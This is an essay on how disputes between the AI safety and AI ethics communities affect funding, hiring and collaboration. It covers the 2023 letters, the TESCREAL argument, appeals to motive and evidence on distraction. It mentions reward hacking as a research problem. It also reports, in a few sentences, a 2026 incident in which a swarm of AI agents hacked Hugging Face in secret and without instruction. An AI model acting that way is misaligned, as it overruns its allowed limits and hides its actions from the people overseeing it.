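# How disputes between the AI safety and AI ethics communities affect who is funded, hired and accepted as a collaborator

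## The two communities and what they disagree about

Two research communities study the harms of artificial intelligence. People in AI safety work mainly on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems and on the catastrophes such systems could cause. People in AI ethics work mainly on issues with systems already in use, such as bias, injustice, labour conditions and privacy, and on who should answer for the damage. Both groups want AI that does not hurt people, but they have been on bad terms for years. In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, a Vox writer asked whether the two camps got along and answered "Hahaha, no." Since members of both groups review grant applications, hire staff and choose co-authors, their quarrel can affect other people's careers.

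### Origins, venues and employers

AI safety began in philosophy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could end human civilisation. Häggström (2024), who places himself on the safety side, sets out the argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He says that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever is needed to take over the world, and that engineers may do so fairly soon. Unless they match the machine's goals closely to human values, it may pursue other goals at people's expense. He concludes that this poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

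In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

AI safety's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They started with global poverty, but many later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if people not yet born count as much as people alive now, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction outweighs most other good works. Not everyone in AI safety accepts this argument. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within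 ten years can reject it and still fear for people already alive.

AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how technology is made and used. A typical case is a credit model that sets a lower limit for a woman than for a man with the same qualifications. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees old inequalities that a technical system now reproduces at scale, and asks whose interests the objective served.

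The two communities also publish in different places. The two main AI ethics conferences are the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES proceedings, but had to gather most of their 1,780 safety papers from 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers.

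Employers of safety researchers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research, several university centres, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Ethics researchers work mostly in universities, in teams inside technology companies and at a few independent institutes. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known ethics researchers, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

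### The points of dispute

The disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control contributes to most of the others. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people in AI safety generally think continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. If the danger is real, work on present harms alone can look futile. If it is imaginary, attention to it wastes resources that could help people suffering now, and those who keep raising it start to look as if they are hyping AI to sell it. Bristow and colleagues note that estimates of the risk also affect how far each side credits the other with good faith.

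The second difference is about values, and it would remain even if the two communities agreed on the odds of disaster. Safety research mostly reflects the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens today. Evidence about the odds can't settle how to weigh a small chance of a disaster for everyone against an injustice that is certain but affects only a few.

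The two communities' research overlaps more than their worldviews do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common risks in safety papers were faults of design and measurement, such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks, rather than extinction. Both communities study why AI systems are hard to understand, though with different people in mind. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want one that lets an engineer monitor and control the model.

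### Why the labels are disputed

Almost every name for the two sides draws objections. Commentators long called the ethics agenda "near-term" and the safety agenda "long-term". Bristow and colleagues object that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. They add that "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and that "long-term" flatters the people who adopt it.

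Häggström wants both terms dropped because forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI have shortened. In 2020 the most respected estimate put the median arrival three decades away, but by 2024 many forecasters spoke of single-digit years. Forecasts have since shortened further. In September, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Amodei may be wrong, but "long-term" does not describe a danger he fears could arrive within a year.

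The word "safety" causes more trouble, since access to funding, jobs and collaborations can depend on it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that many safety researchers define their field as the prevention of harm from AI systems. That definition covers a study of discriminatory hiring software. In practice, however, the same researchers and their organisations often reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems, which marginalises or excludes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend applying the broad definition as written.

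Some critics object to the term "AI safety" even when it is defined broadly. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave it a deliberately broad definition that included threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that this definition could still narrow the debate, because calls for "safety" in American prison policy had already reduced structural reforms to administrative projects.

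"Ethics" is no better as a name, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Many researchers also fit neither label. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the vocabulary of their papers and found that 51% of those with at least two papers used terms from both fields. The test is loose, because a single keyword from the other field's list was enough, but the result is evidence against the idea that the two communities are completely separate.

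### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached the wider public in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and also whether machines should spread propaganda and automate away all jobs. They wanted new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people have signed.

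The letter's drafters cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, to support their claim that AI poses profound risks. Its authors, including Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

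The paper's authors replied jointly on 31 March, on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores such harms; critics have since grouped it with related ideologies in their criticism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output, and the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

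The charge of omission was only partly fair. The letter contains nothing about exploited workers or stolen data, but its signatories did warn about propaganda and ask for liability. The DAIR authors endorsed watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. The two groups therefore agreed on some rules but disagreed about why they were needed. The signatories thought the machines were becoming dangerously capable, while the DAIR authors considered that description hype that drew attention away from the companies responsible.

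The signatories of a one-sentence statement released on 30 May said that governments and societies everywhere should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the preamble, carried in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and that a short text might help. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that society had to deal with immediate risks as well. The statement itself mentioned neither those risks nor any of the rules that both sides had supported in March. The presence of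 company heads among the signatories also fitted a suspicion, recorded by Bristow and colleagues, that talk of extinction helps technology firms by making their products sound powerful.

Journalists began to ask about a "schism". Bender rejected the word in a post that OODA Loop excerpted, arguing that a schism breaks apart something that was once whole and that the two communities never were. Her description of one side as inspired by "fantasies" and the other as addressing "actual harms" is hardly neutral, but her historical point holds up well. The communities came from different disciplines, and many of their members had never had much to do with one another. They can therefore publish and hire separately without either having excluded the other.

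### The debate in late 2026

Company chiefs and heads of government have since begun to discuss loss of control. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without alerting any human. In September Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within days. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked for a government power to halt the development of dangerous models, and that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the companies pleading for strict limits that day.

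The Hugging Face break-in is directly relevant to the main factual dispute. Agents can evidently coordinate in secret and do things nobody told them to do, but the incident does not settle whether they could escape control permanently.

Gebru's objection is much the same as in March 2023, though she now directs more of it at the executives. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), she described the companies' warnings as "regulatory capture", an industry's success in shaping the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, the firms sell faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law.

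The two communities no longer cover the whole field, if they ever did. Texas Public Radio also describes accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible; a populist right worried about jobs and corporate power; and a group that regards AI as a normal technology. The factions also shift. Brockman, who signed the essay in favour of limits in November, had earlier co-founded a political fund to campaign against candidates who want regulation.

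### Money, jobs and collaboration

Anyone who wants to do research on the harms of AI needs funding, a job, and other researchers who are willing to write papers with them, invite them to take part, or publish their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect who works with whom and whom officials treat as an expert. They add that this effect grows once funders, departments and journals adopt those boundaries.

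A funder, employer or possible co-author can turn someone down because of different priorities, different training or hostility towards the other community. A foundation that ranks loss of control over AI above everything else will reject a study of biased hiring software, whoever applies. A laboratory looking for someone to study the inner workings of a neural network will pass over a sociologist, and a project built on interviews with content moderators has little use for a specialist in reinforcement learning. When the reason is hostility, the applicant has the right subject and skills but is refused because of the camp the applicant belongs to, or seems to belong to.

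Differences in priorities and training would keep the two communities apart even if their members got on well. Only hostility is an effect of the conflict itself, so figures on separation prove little about the conflict. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the co-authorship ties in their network joined researchers of the same category, but priorities, training or hostility could explain that. In a single case, even the person making the decision can find it hard to tell these causes apart. A reviewer who has come to despise longtermists may sincerely rank their research low, and will give priorities as the reason.

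## How arguments about motives become grounds for exclusion

A reviewer who despises longtermists has usually accepted some explanation of why longtermists believe what they do. Each community explains the other's beliefs in this way, sometimes from history and sometimes from guesswork. Either kind of explanation can lead people to treat a disagreement about AI as a reason to refuse someone a grant, a job or co-authorship.

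### From disagreement to refusal

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control. At first each thinks the other is mistaken, and they argue about the claim itself. One points to what AI agents already do without instructions, and the other asks how exactly extinction would come about. Then one of them stops asking whether the other is right and starts asking why the other believes it. The answer may be an ideology, a psychological need or a salary. Once the researcher accepts that answer, every new argument from the opponent looks like more evidence of the motive, and replying seems pointless. Soon the opponent appears to have no place in the field. The suspicion spreads to anyone who funds, hires or writes with the opponent, because working together is seen as giving the opponent credibility.

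Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for efforts to settle who counts as a legitimate member of a field. All fields do it, often for good reason. Astronomers don't ask astrologers to review their papers, and they can explain what is wrong with astrology. An argument about motives lets people exclude others without explaining what is wrong with their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a lot depends on where the boundary is drawn.

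Many researchers never argue about the other community's motives. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists four ways in which, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, members of the two communities deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Theories about the other side's motives are found mostly in radical confrontation, and researchers who have disengaged may have no theory about the other side.

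Bristow and colleagues report that some critics reject bridging the divide or finding value on both sides, but believe these critics are a minority. People can also object to a particular person because of their affiliation, as when staff at a US government agency reportedly resisted the expected appointment of the safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2024.

### The TESCREAL argument

The most elaborate account of motives comes from AI ethics. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, examined the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could in principle do any intellectual task. They asked why so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal, and attributed this partly to profit and partly to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL.

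Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits. Extropians and cosmists imagine posthuman minds spreading through space, while singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence to transform civilisation. Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. The last two movements on the list are effective altruism and longtermism.

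Gebru and Torres begin with the history of the TESCREAL movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other movements all have close ties to it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres names some of the people involved. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement before Bostrom became a leading longtermist and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong.

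Gebru and Torres next claim that eugenic attitudes survived along with the ideas. Jaiswal reports that they cite a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list. Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom worried that civilisation might suffer if less intellectually gifted people had more children.

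The third premise concerns money. According to a count relayed by Jaiswal, current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have given these movements tens of billions of dollars. Torres describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk. Some of the same people therefore paid both for building AGI and for warning about it. Gebru's institute, DAIR, says on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the article, that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power as a result, while its members talk about safety and the benefit of humanity to evade accountability.

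Gebru and Torres make two arguments that don't depend on where anyone's ideas came from, and one is about engineering. In their article's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. If so, a laboratory that promises "safe AGI" is promising something it cannot verify. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a limited, well-defined purpose.

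The other part of Torres's argument starts from Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. On that figure, cutting the risk of losing this future by one in a trillion trillion would be worth 10^34 lives on average, far more than the eight billion people now alive. Torres asks what a person who reasons like this would refuse to do to protect such a future. That is a fair question for anyone who accepts the arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on what Julian Huxley believed.

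The argument also has a suitable subject for a history, since explaining why people set out to build AGI requires looking at the founders' beliefs and their donors. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI shares the ideologies.

The TESCREAL label causes problems when people use it to judge individuals. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to" more than one. The looser definition could cover a doctoral student who reads LessWrong and once took a grant from an effective altruist foundation, even if the student rejects the idea of posthuman civilisations. Torres ends by urging people to name, criticise and resist the movement, which he describes as a kind of religion for atheists. A funder who accepted both the looser definition and this advice would have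 grounds to turn the student away.

The suspicion extends to people who want AI development to slow down. Häggström recounts a podcast interview in which Torres argued that they share their roots with those who want to speed it up, and will join the race once they think they can control the machines. Häggström finds some support for this. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction but kept racing, and until recently safety researchers hardly dared to discuss a slowdown for fear of seeming like Luddites. But Torres is predicting what a diverse group of people will do later, which is little help in deciding whether to work with any one of them on a slowdown now.

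### Replies to the argument

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the diagnosis. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but Brennan observes that both assume human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread among the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share premises of liberal democracy that a medieval visitor would need explained. But a person can take part in a conversation without accepting all its premises. Brennan points out that effective altruists can worry about AI while rejecting transhumanism, and complains that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the rest.

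Brennan also disputes that the moral arithmetic explains what people do. Those who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, so they are not acting on a one-in-a-billion chance for the sake of future digital minds. Philosophers in these movements mostly regard arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to resolve. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

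*Against TESCREALISM*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that critics can discredit any idea by grouping it with bad ones, just as an opponent of atheism can bring up the people killed by godless regimes. That is true of arbitrary groupings, but the one Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL isn't wholly arbitrary, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky each belong under several of its headings and the movements share members and donors. Gebru and Torres therefore have evidence of a connection, but it is harder for them to show how much follows from it.

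The argument that we risk losing control of AI depends very little on the seven ideologies. Häggström's basic case for that risk doesn't mention posthumans, IQ or trillions of future lives. Readers could find it convincing or weak whether they accept all seven ideologies or reject them. Whether an advanced AI would resist being shut down depends on how it works, and the history of eugenics provides no evidence about that.

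Where an idea came from matters more for values and definitions. Torres points out that Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia, so a researcher who adopts the term may also adopt a judgement about which futures are worth having. Bristow and colleagues suggest a way to separate the term from the judgement, using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. A concept is a general idea that most people accept, such as justice, and a conception is one detailed version of it. They think the TESCREAL criticism applies to one conception of AI safety, which includes a view of AGI's proper place in human history. Other conceptions are possible, and critics could help develop them.

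Brennan also argues partly from motives. At the end of the essay, Brennan attributes Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress, which Brennan says is why Torres can dismiss everyone under the label. Brennan has quotations to support this description, including Torres's call to slow or stop innovation. But a machine with no defined use would be hard to test even if Torres rejected all technological progress.

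### Explanations from the safety side

In his own essay, Häggström says he thinks AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain why, and that the explanations they do give tend to fail under scrutiny. He reasons that they would use strong arguments if they had them. Since they still dismiss the risk, he looks for psychological causes and offers three, but warns that this is the most speculative part of the essay.

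Dismissing AI safety can become a habit. AI ethicists often begin talks by joking about the *Terminator* films and setting such scenarios aside. They may only want to sound level-headed, but Häggström suspects that people who repeat the joke often enough come to believe that AI safety is silly. His example is Melanie Mitchell, who dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023.

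He next turns to ideology. He believes many AI ethicists view every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't fit that view. To escape the discomfort this causes, they may treat even weak evidence against the danger as conclusive.

In his last explanation, Häggström puts some of the blame on his own community. AI safety researchers have often defended their work with longtermist arguments, which may have led ethicists to think the matter isn't urgent. Häggström has used such arguments himself and still considers them valid, but he now thinks it is simpler to tell people that AI could kill them and their families within years.

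This third suggestion is the most useful, because someone could test it by presenting the danger with and without the longtermist argument and comparing the reactions. It also doesn't require ethicists to be irrational. The other two have a similar weakness to the TESCREAL argument, though Häggström advances them far more tentatively. People with any politics can find a threat awkward. Ethicists have a similar theory about safety researchers, whom they describe as affluent, highly educated white men who overlook harms that fall mainly on others. Social background could be used to explain away either side's judgement.

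Häggström's starting point is doubtful too. His typical example of a weak counterargument comes from his own debate with the ethicist Virginia Dignum. Bristow and colleagues list several published objections: that safety researchers put numbers on catastrophes without evidence, that they draw poor analogies with nuclear weapons, and that they fail to describe how AI would cause extinction. They cite, among other works, the philosopher David Thorstad's article against the idea of runaway machine intelligence, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024, a month before Häggström finished his essay. These objections may be mistaken, and some are less convincing now, since it is harder to call autonomous agents hype after the Hugging Face break-in. But evidence about AI systems weakened them, and no discovery about the critics' psychology could have done that.

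Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues that the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms makes little sense if taken literally, because any cause distracts from every other, yet most causes don't draw this accusation. He thinks the dispute is really about group status. In his view, promoting a cause also raises the standing of the people associated with it, and one group's standing can rise only if another's falls. He doesn't suppose that anyone consciously thinks this way.

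Status rivalry surely exists in research, and Byrnes's model applies to safety researchers as much as anyone. But it is seriously flawed as an answer to ethicists, because a sincere denial can't disprove an unconscious motive, and it is hard to see what else an ethicist could say. Their literal claim is much easier to examine, since a foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between applicants. Bristow and colleagues count Byrnes's reading among the ways people have dismissed the concerns of AI ethics.

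### Who asks whom to be quiet

Häggström began his essay expecting to find both sides accusing each other equally of stealing attention, but he concluded that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". He cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* whose title told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and a complaint in *Science* that safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". From the safety side he found little beyond an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and comparisons such as Geoffrey Hinton's claim that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to ethicists' work, but they are annoyed by the demand that they stop talking about their own.

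His examples are real and the pattern is plausible, but he did not count statements on each side, and he says openly that he sympathizes with AI safety. He also measured only demands for silence, which would miss people who ignore a rival's work because they think it unimportant.

One of ethicists' main complaints is that they are ignored. In Bristow and colleagues' catalogue, ethicists say that safety researchers play down the harms ethicists study, disregard their expertise and treat their concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". Many who spent their careers warning about algorithms struggled to get attention or funding. Some suffered professionally for speaking up, often at companies that now invest in AI safety or at least profess concern about it. They then watched members of the safety community gloat over the press coverage that safety was getting.

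Safety researchers have similar complaints. They say ethicists answer them with insults, calling existential risk a fetish or a pseudo-religion and large language models "spicy autocorrect". They object to being accused of holding a corrupt ideology, and report social and professional punishment for raising serious concerns in good faith.

The catalogue lists what members of each group resent but doesn't establish how often any of it happens. It also combines grievances against different parties. A company that punishes an employee for criticising its products may be doing so to protect its business, not because of the dispute between the two communities. If the company later hires safety researchers, that makes the injury worse without making those researchers responsible for it.

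Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and to keep attention on the conflict as a whole. These include the sources for the phrase "pet issues" and for their statement that the conflict affects how far people trust each other and collaborate. Readers who want to check these points have to write to them for the details. They also declined to name the people who commented on drafts. These precautions suggest that Bristow and colleagues considered the subject risky for those involved, which is some evidence of a hostile climate, but not of who is to blame.

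### When a motive counts as evidence

Motives matter when people have to rely on a speaker's word. If an employee of an AI company describes how an unreleased model behaves, outsiders can't inspect the model, so they need to know whether the employee holds shares, has a grievance or stands to gain from a new law. Concealing such an interest is a further reason for doubt. Motives matter in the same way for a confidential reference or a forecast based on private information.

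Anyone can examine the premises of a public argument and look for gaps, and any flaw is there whether or not the writer was paid. A writer's interest in the conclusion may be a good reason to check the argument more carefully, but the check is still necessary. Even a proven bias can only help explain an error that someone has already found.

By this standard, ethicists are right to be wary when the head of an AI company describes the dangerous powers of a product that nobody else has seen. Talk of extinction can make a company's products sound powerful, and Bristow and colleagues explain that it can also attract staff and investors and encourage regulations that burden smaller competitors. Häggström is too quick to call it a conspiracy theory to suggest that people raise these fears on purpose to distract the public, since a company can pursue an obvious commercial interest without any conspiracy.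 But that interest is not evidence for or against a published argument by an academic who has no stake in the company. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests unintentionally.

An accusation can combine a claim about what someone did with a claim about their motive. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of a "malicious cut" in their quotation from Hinton. Hinton called superhuman AI the more serious threat, then said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the 14 words that made the second point. Anyone can compare the two versions, and the omission makes Hinton sound more dismissive than he was. But the texts can't show whether Gebru and Torres acted from malice.

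### Arguments about motives in the politics of 2026

Executives and officials with little sympathy for either community now use similar arguments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, responded in The Free Press, an American outlet. According to the Free Press Journal, he called effective altruism the ideological force behind AI safety and said its followers were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and convicted fraudster, as an example of how such language can hide self-interest. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. That would leave no room for the audits and liability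 rules that ethicists want or the limits that safety researchers want.

Torres had cited Bankman-Fried in 2023 in arguing against the same movement. But Torres wants to slow or stop AI development, while Sankar was attacking people who call for that. If the same origins can be used to discredit both the race to build AGI and the campaign to slow it down, they are a poor guide to which is right.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, focused on how Coxon's message spread. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article defending Sacks, describes how three professional advocates reposted the message within 15 minutes. The article traces funding to a fund associated with Tallinn, which in 2025 recommended $516,000 for one advocate's organisation, Encode AI, and more than $2 million for another's, the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

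Some of this criticism is fair. Many people listened to Coxon because he had worked inside Anthropic, so it matters that he produced no internal documents and answered "No, not yet" when *WIRED* asked whether the company was cutting corners. Tallinn's position on both sides is relevant to how independent the groups are, although the fund publishes its grants and the writer admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. But the article then advises citizens to ask about the groups' independence "before asking about their model of the future". Here it uses the groups' funding in place of an answer to their forecasts, which are public and which anyone can criticise.

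*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October investigation by the student newspaper the Stanford Review, relies on weaker links. To connect the organisers of an open letter by AI employees with effective altruism, it cites one man's online forum account, held since 2015, his 2016 conference talk and another man's political donation, and presents these as evidence of a premeditated campaign. Brennan had already pointed out, in reply to Torres, that all social movements raise money and court influential people. If a ten-year-old conference talk is enough to make someone suspect, most people who have worked in AI safety for long would be suspect.

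One common charge is that AI companies encourage fear as marketing, or to obtain regulations that suit them. TheZvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that AI companies discourage their own staff from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Employees who want to speak freely often resign first. This counts against the idea that the companies want as much alarm as possible. It is weaker evidence that they aren't seeking favourable regulation, because a company with that aim might well let its chief executive speak about the danger and keep everyone else quiet.

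## Whether attention and money for one side cost the other

Some critics charge that talk of extinction distracts from the present harms that ethicists study, which then get less attention and money than they otherwise would. This is a claim about cause and effect, so people can examine it without knowing anyone's motives. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Critics repeated the charge during the wave of warnings in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) names job losses and environmental damage from data centres among the harms that such warnings obscure. Ball (2026) makes the charge in a headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

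People who make this claim may mean that the public worries less about bias or surveillance, that legislators and officials spend their time on catastrophes and write weaker rules about everything else, or that funders give ethicists less money for research. Each effect depends on different people, so evidence about one doesn't settle the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about biased hiring software even if a foundation stopped funding research on it.

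The charge that safety work distracts from ethics work is also separate from the charge that it wastes money. Money spent on keeping AI under human control is wasted if AI could never escape it, even if none of that money would have gone to ethicists. But if the danger is real, the spending may be justified even if it leaves ethicists worse off.

### When a smaller share is a loss

Häggström writes that AI safety and AI ethics may draw on a fixed pool of attention and money, so that any gain for one is taken from the other. But Häggström adds that interest in AI safety might also persuade people that AI's effects on society matter in general, which would enlarge the pool and could bring more attention and money to AI ethics.

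If the total pool of money or attention is C and AI ethics holds a share s of it, ethicists receive sC. If the pool changes to C′ and the share to s′, they are worse off only when s′C′ is less than sC, which means the pool has grown by a smaller factor than s/s′.

Suppose AI safety and AI ethics share a funding pool of $100 million, and ethicists' share falls from 60% to 45%. If the pool has stayed the same, ethicists have lost $15 million of their original $60 million. If it has grown by half, they have gained $7.5 million. If it has grown by a third, to about $133 million, they still have $60 million, and all the new money has gone to AI safety, whose budget has risen from $40 million to about $73 million. Ethicists may feel pushed aside in that case, even though their funding has not fallen.

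This example compares one year with the next, but testing the distraction claim requires comparing what ethicists received with what they would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Suppose the success of ChatGPT would have enlarged the pool by half anyway, and ethicists would have kept their 60%. They would then have received $90 million, so their $67.5 million is more than they had the previous year but $22.5 million less than they would have had without the extinction debate. Nobody can observe the world without that debate, so a comparison of before and after can't show whether it reduced ethicists' funding.

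How fixed the supply of money or attention is depends on who controls it and over what period. A donor who has budgeted a fixed sum for AI this year must refuse one applicant to accept another, but can budget more next year, and new donors may appear. Conference organisers have a limited number of speaking slots and can add more only if they have a free room and hour. Legislators perhaps have the least room to expand, since a legislative session lasts a set number of days and they must also spend time on housing and health.

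### Public attention

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer to the safety side, compared several measures of attention and money before and after that spring's open letters. After the letters, people searched Google for prominent ethicists and their organisations about as often as before or more often, and ethicists gained Twitter followers at least as fast.

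Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of the extinction debate from general excitement about AI. He modelled searches since January 2022, assuming that interest in AI as a whole influenced both searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero, though the one for "AI ethics" was slightly negative.

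Häggström thinks these results point quite clearly to a substantial gain for AI ethics in 2023, but says too much else was happening to establish the cause. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter calling for a pause, and generative AI was making people curious about almost every AI question. Grunewald admits that his model probably omits such influences and calls each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

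Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about extinction. Daniel Friedrich ran a survey experiment in 2023 as a four-week course project, with 82 respondents, whom he describes as students. Those asked about AI safety first rated AI bias as no less important and were no less supportive of research funding to deal with it, and they were more supportive of policies against it. But 82 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, positive or negative. Friedrich also tested the effect of each topic on the other with three measures, and one of those six comparisons could easily come out positive by chance.

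*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three much larger experiments. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans online in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

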